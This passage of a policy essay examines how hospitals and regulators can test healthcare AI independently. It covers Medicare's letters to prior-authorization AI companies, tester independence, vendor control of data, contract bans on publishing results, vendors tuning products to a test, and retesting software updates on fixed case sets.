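Medicare later checked on the companies. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026). One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. It said it had resolved most of the causes, and another company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary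 care. But in feedback that EFF published, doctors described patients who were in pain while they waited for approval.

Late decisions are easy to count from dates, but another clinician has to read the case to find out whether a denial was correct. EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or hallucinations, and after the first release it said that important questions about the AI systems remained. Medicare could answer some of those questions by sending a random sample of approvals and denials to clinicians who do not know what the company decided.

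The payment rules weaken any such check. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, and a poor score for quality cuts their payment by only 5% to 10%. If denying more requests raises a company's payments by more than about 11%, the company earns more even after the largest cut. It earns nothing from denials that patients overturn on appeal, but that protects only the patients who appeal.

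### Who pays testers, and what they can see and publish

Testers often depend on the company whose product they are judging. In the review of eye-imaging products, only 50 of 131 studies (38%) were independent of the manufacturer. A manufacturer can reasonably pay for some of the testing, but letting it also choose the tester is a problem, because a strict tester may not be hired again.

An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things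 at once, and pollution is easier to measure than the quality of a medical note. But AI vendors could similarly pay into a fund that assigns laboratories to test their products and repeats a few of the laboratories' tests.

Even an independent tester needs data, and the vendor may control it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* studied a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply figures on how much physicians had edited their notes for only 960 of them (13%), so the hospital would not know if the others had needed more editing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports more broadly that outsiders struggle to see a system's results unless the law requires access. A hospital's contract can include the right to export every output, edit and alert. Because McLeod had access to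 its own records, a member of its team was able to recheck all the figures its vendor supplied and found no discrepancies.

Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results. Lawyers call these bans DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. It is unclear how common they are in contracts for hospital AI. Such a ban forces each hospital to repeat work others have already done, and it lets the vendor publicise only the favourable results.

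Governments have sometimes stopped software vendors from restricting what customers say about their products. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers not to publish reviews or test results without its permission. A federal rule adopted in 2020 barred developers of certified health record software from restricting what customers said about its usability, its security and their experience with it. Buyers of AI products that the rule doesn't cover have to strike out such restrictions themselves. If large health systems do this and publish their test results, small hospitals can use them.

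### Products tuned to the test, and updates

A vendor that can practise on a test may improve its score without improving its product. Ontario let vendors generate their notes offline and sign a statement that they had not edited them. Suppose an AI scribe gets a drug name wrong in 40% of its attempts to transcribe a recording. If the vendor runs it three times and submits the best note, there is a 94% chance that the note names the right drug, and the vendor can still truthfully sign the statement.

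The auditor recommended live demonstrations, which prevent repeated attempts. A vendor can still rehearse for a common type of visit, so the cases should also be new to it. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that US guidance tells agencies to test AI before awarding a contract and to use data the vendor cannot access. NIST has long kept its test photographs from vendors. Even hidden tests can leak, because a vendor that submits many versions learns from its scores which changes help. A tester should therefore limit submissions and regularly replace some of the cases.

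Updates are harder to deal with. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, observes that trials of medical AI often evaluate products that keep changing. Readers may not even know which version was tested, since only 27% of the studies of eye-imaging products reported it.

A hospital can retest a tool with less work by keeping a fixed set of cases and running each new version on it. Suppose the old version of a sepsis tool caught 112 of 340 true cases and the new one catches 92. If these were two different sets of patients, the drop from 33% to 27% could easily be chance. When both versions run on the same patients, the hospital can look at the cases where they disagree. If the new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed, the evidence that it is worse is much stronger,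 because two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven only about twice in 1,000 comparisons.

The vendor must not train on the cases the hospital uses for testing. The hospital also needs some recent cases for each test, because old ones cannot reveal a problem with new patients, new equipment or new ways of recording care.

The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. If the agency approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. This gives them a reason to define the tests before they know the results. For a tool outside the FDA's authority, the hospital has to put similar terms in its contract, including notice before an update and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes its tests.
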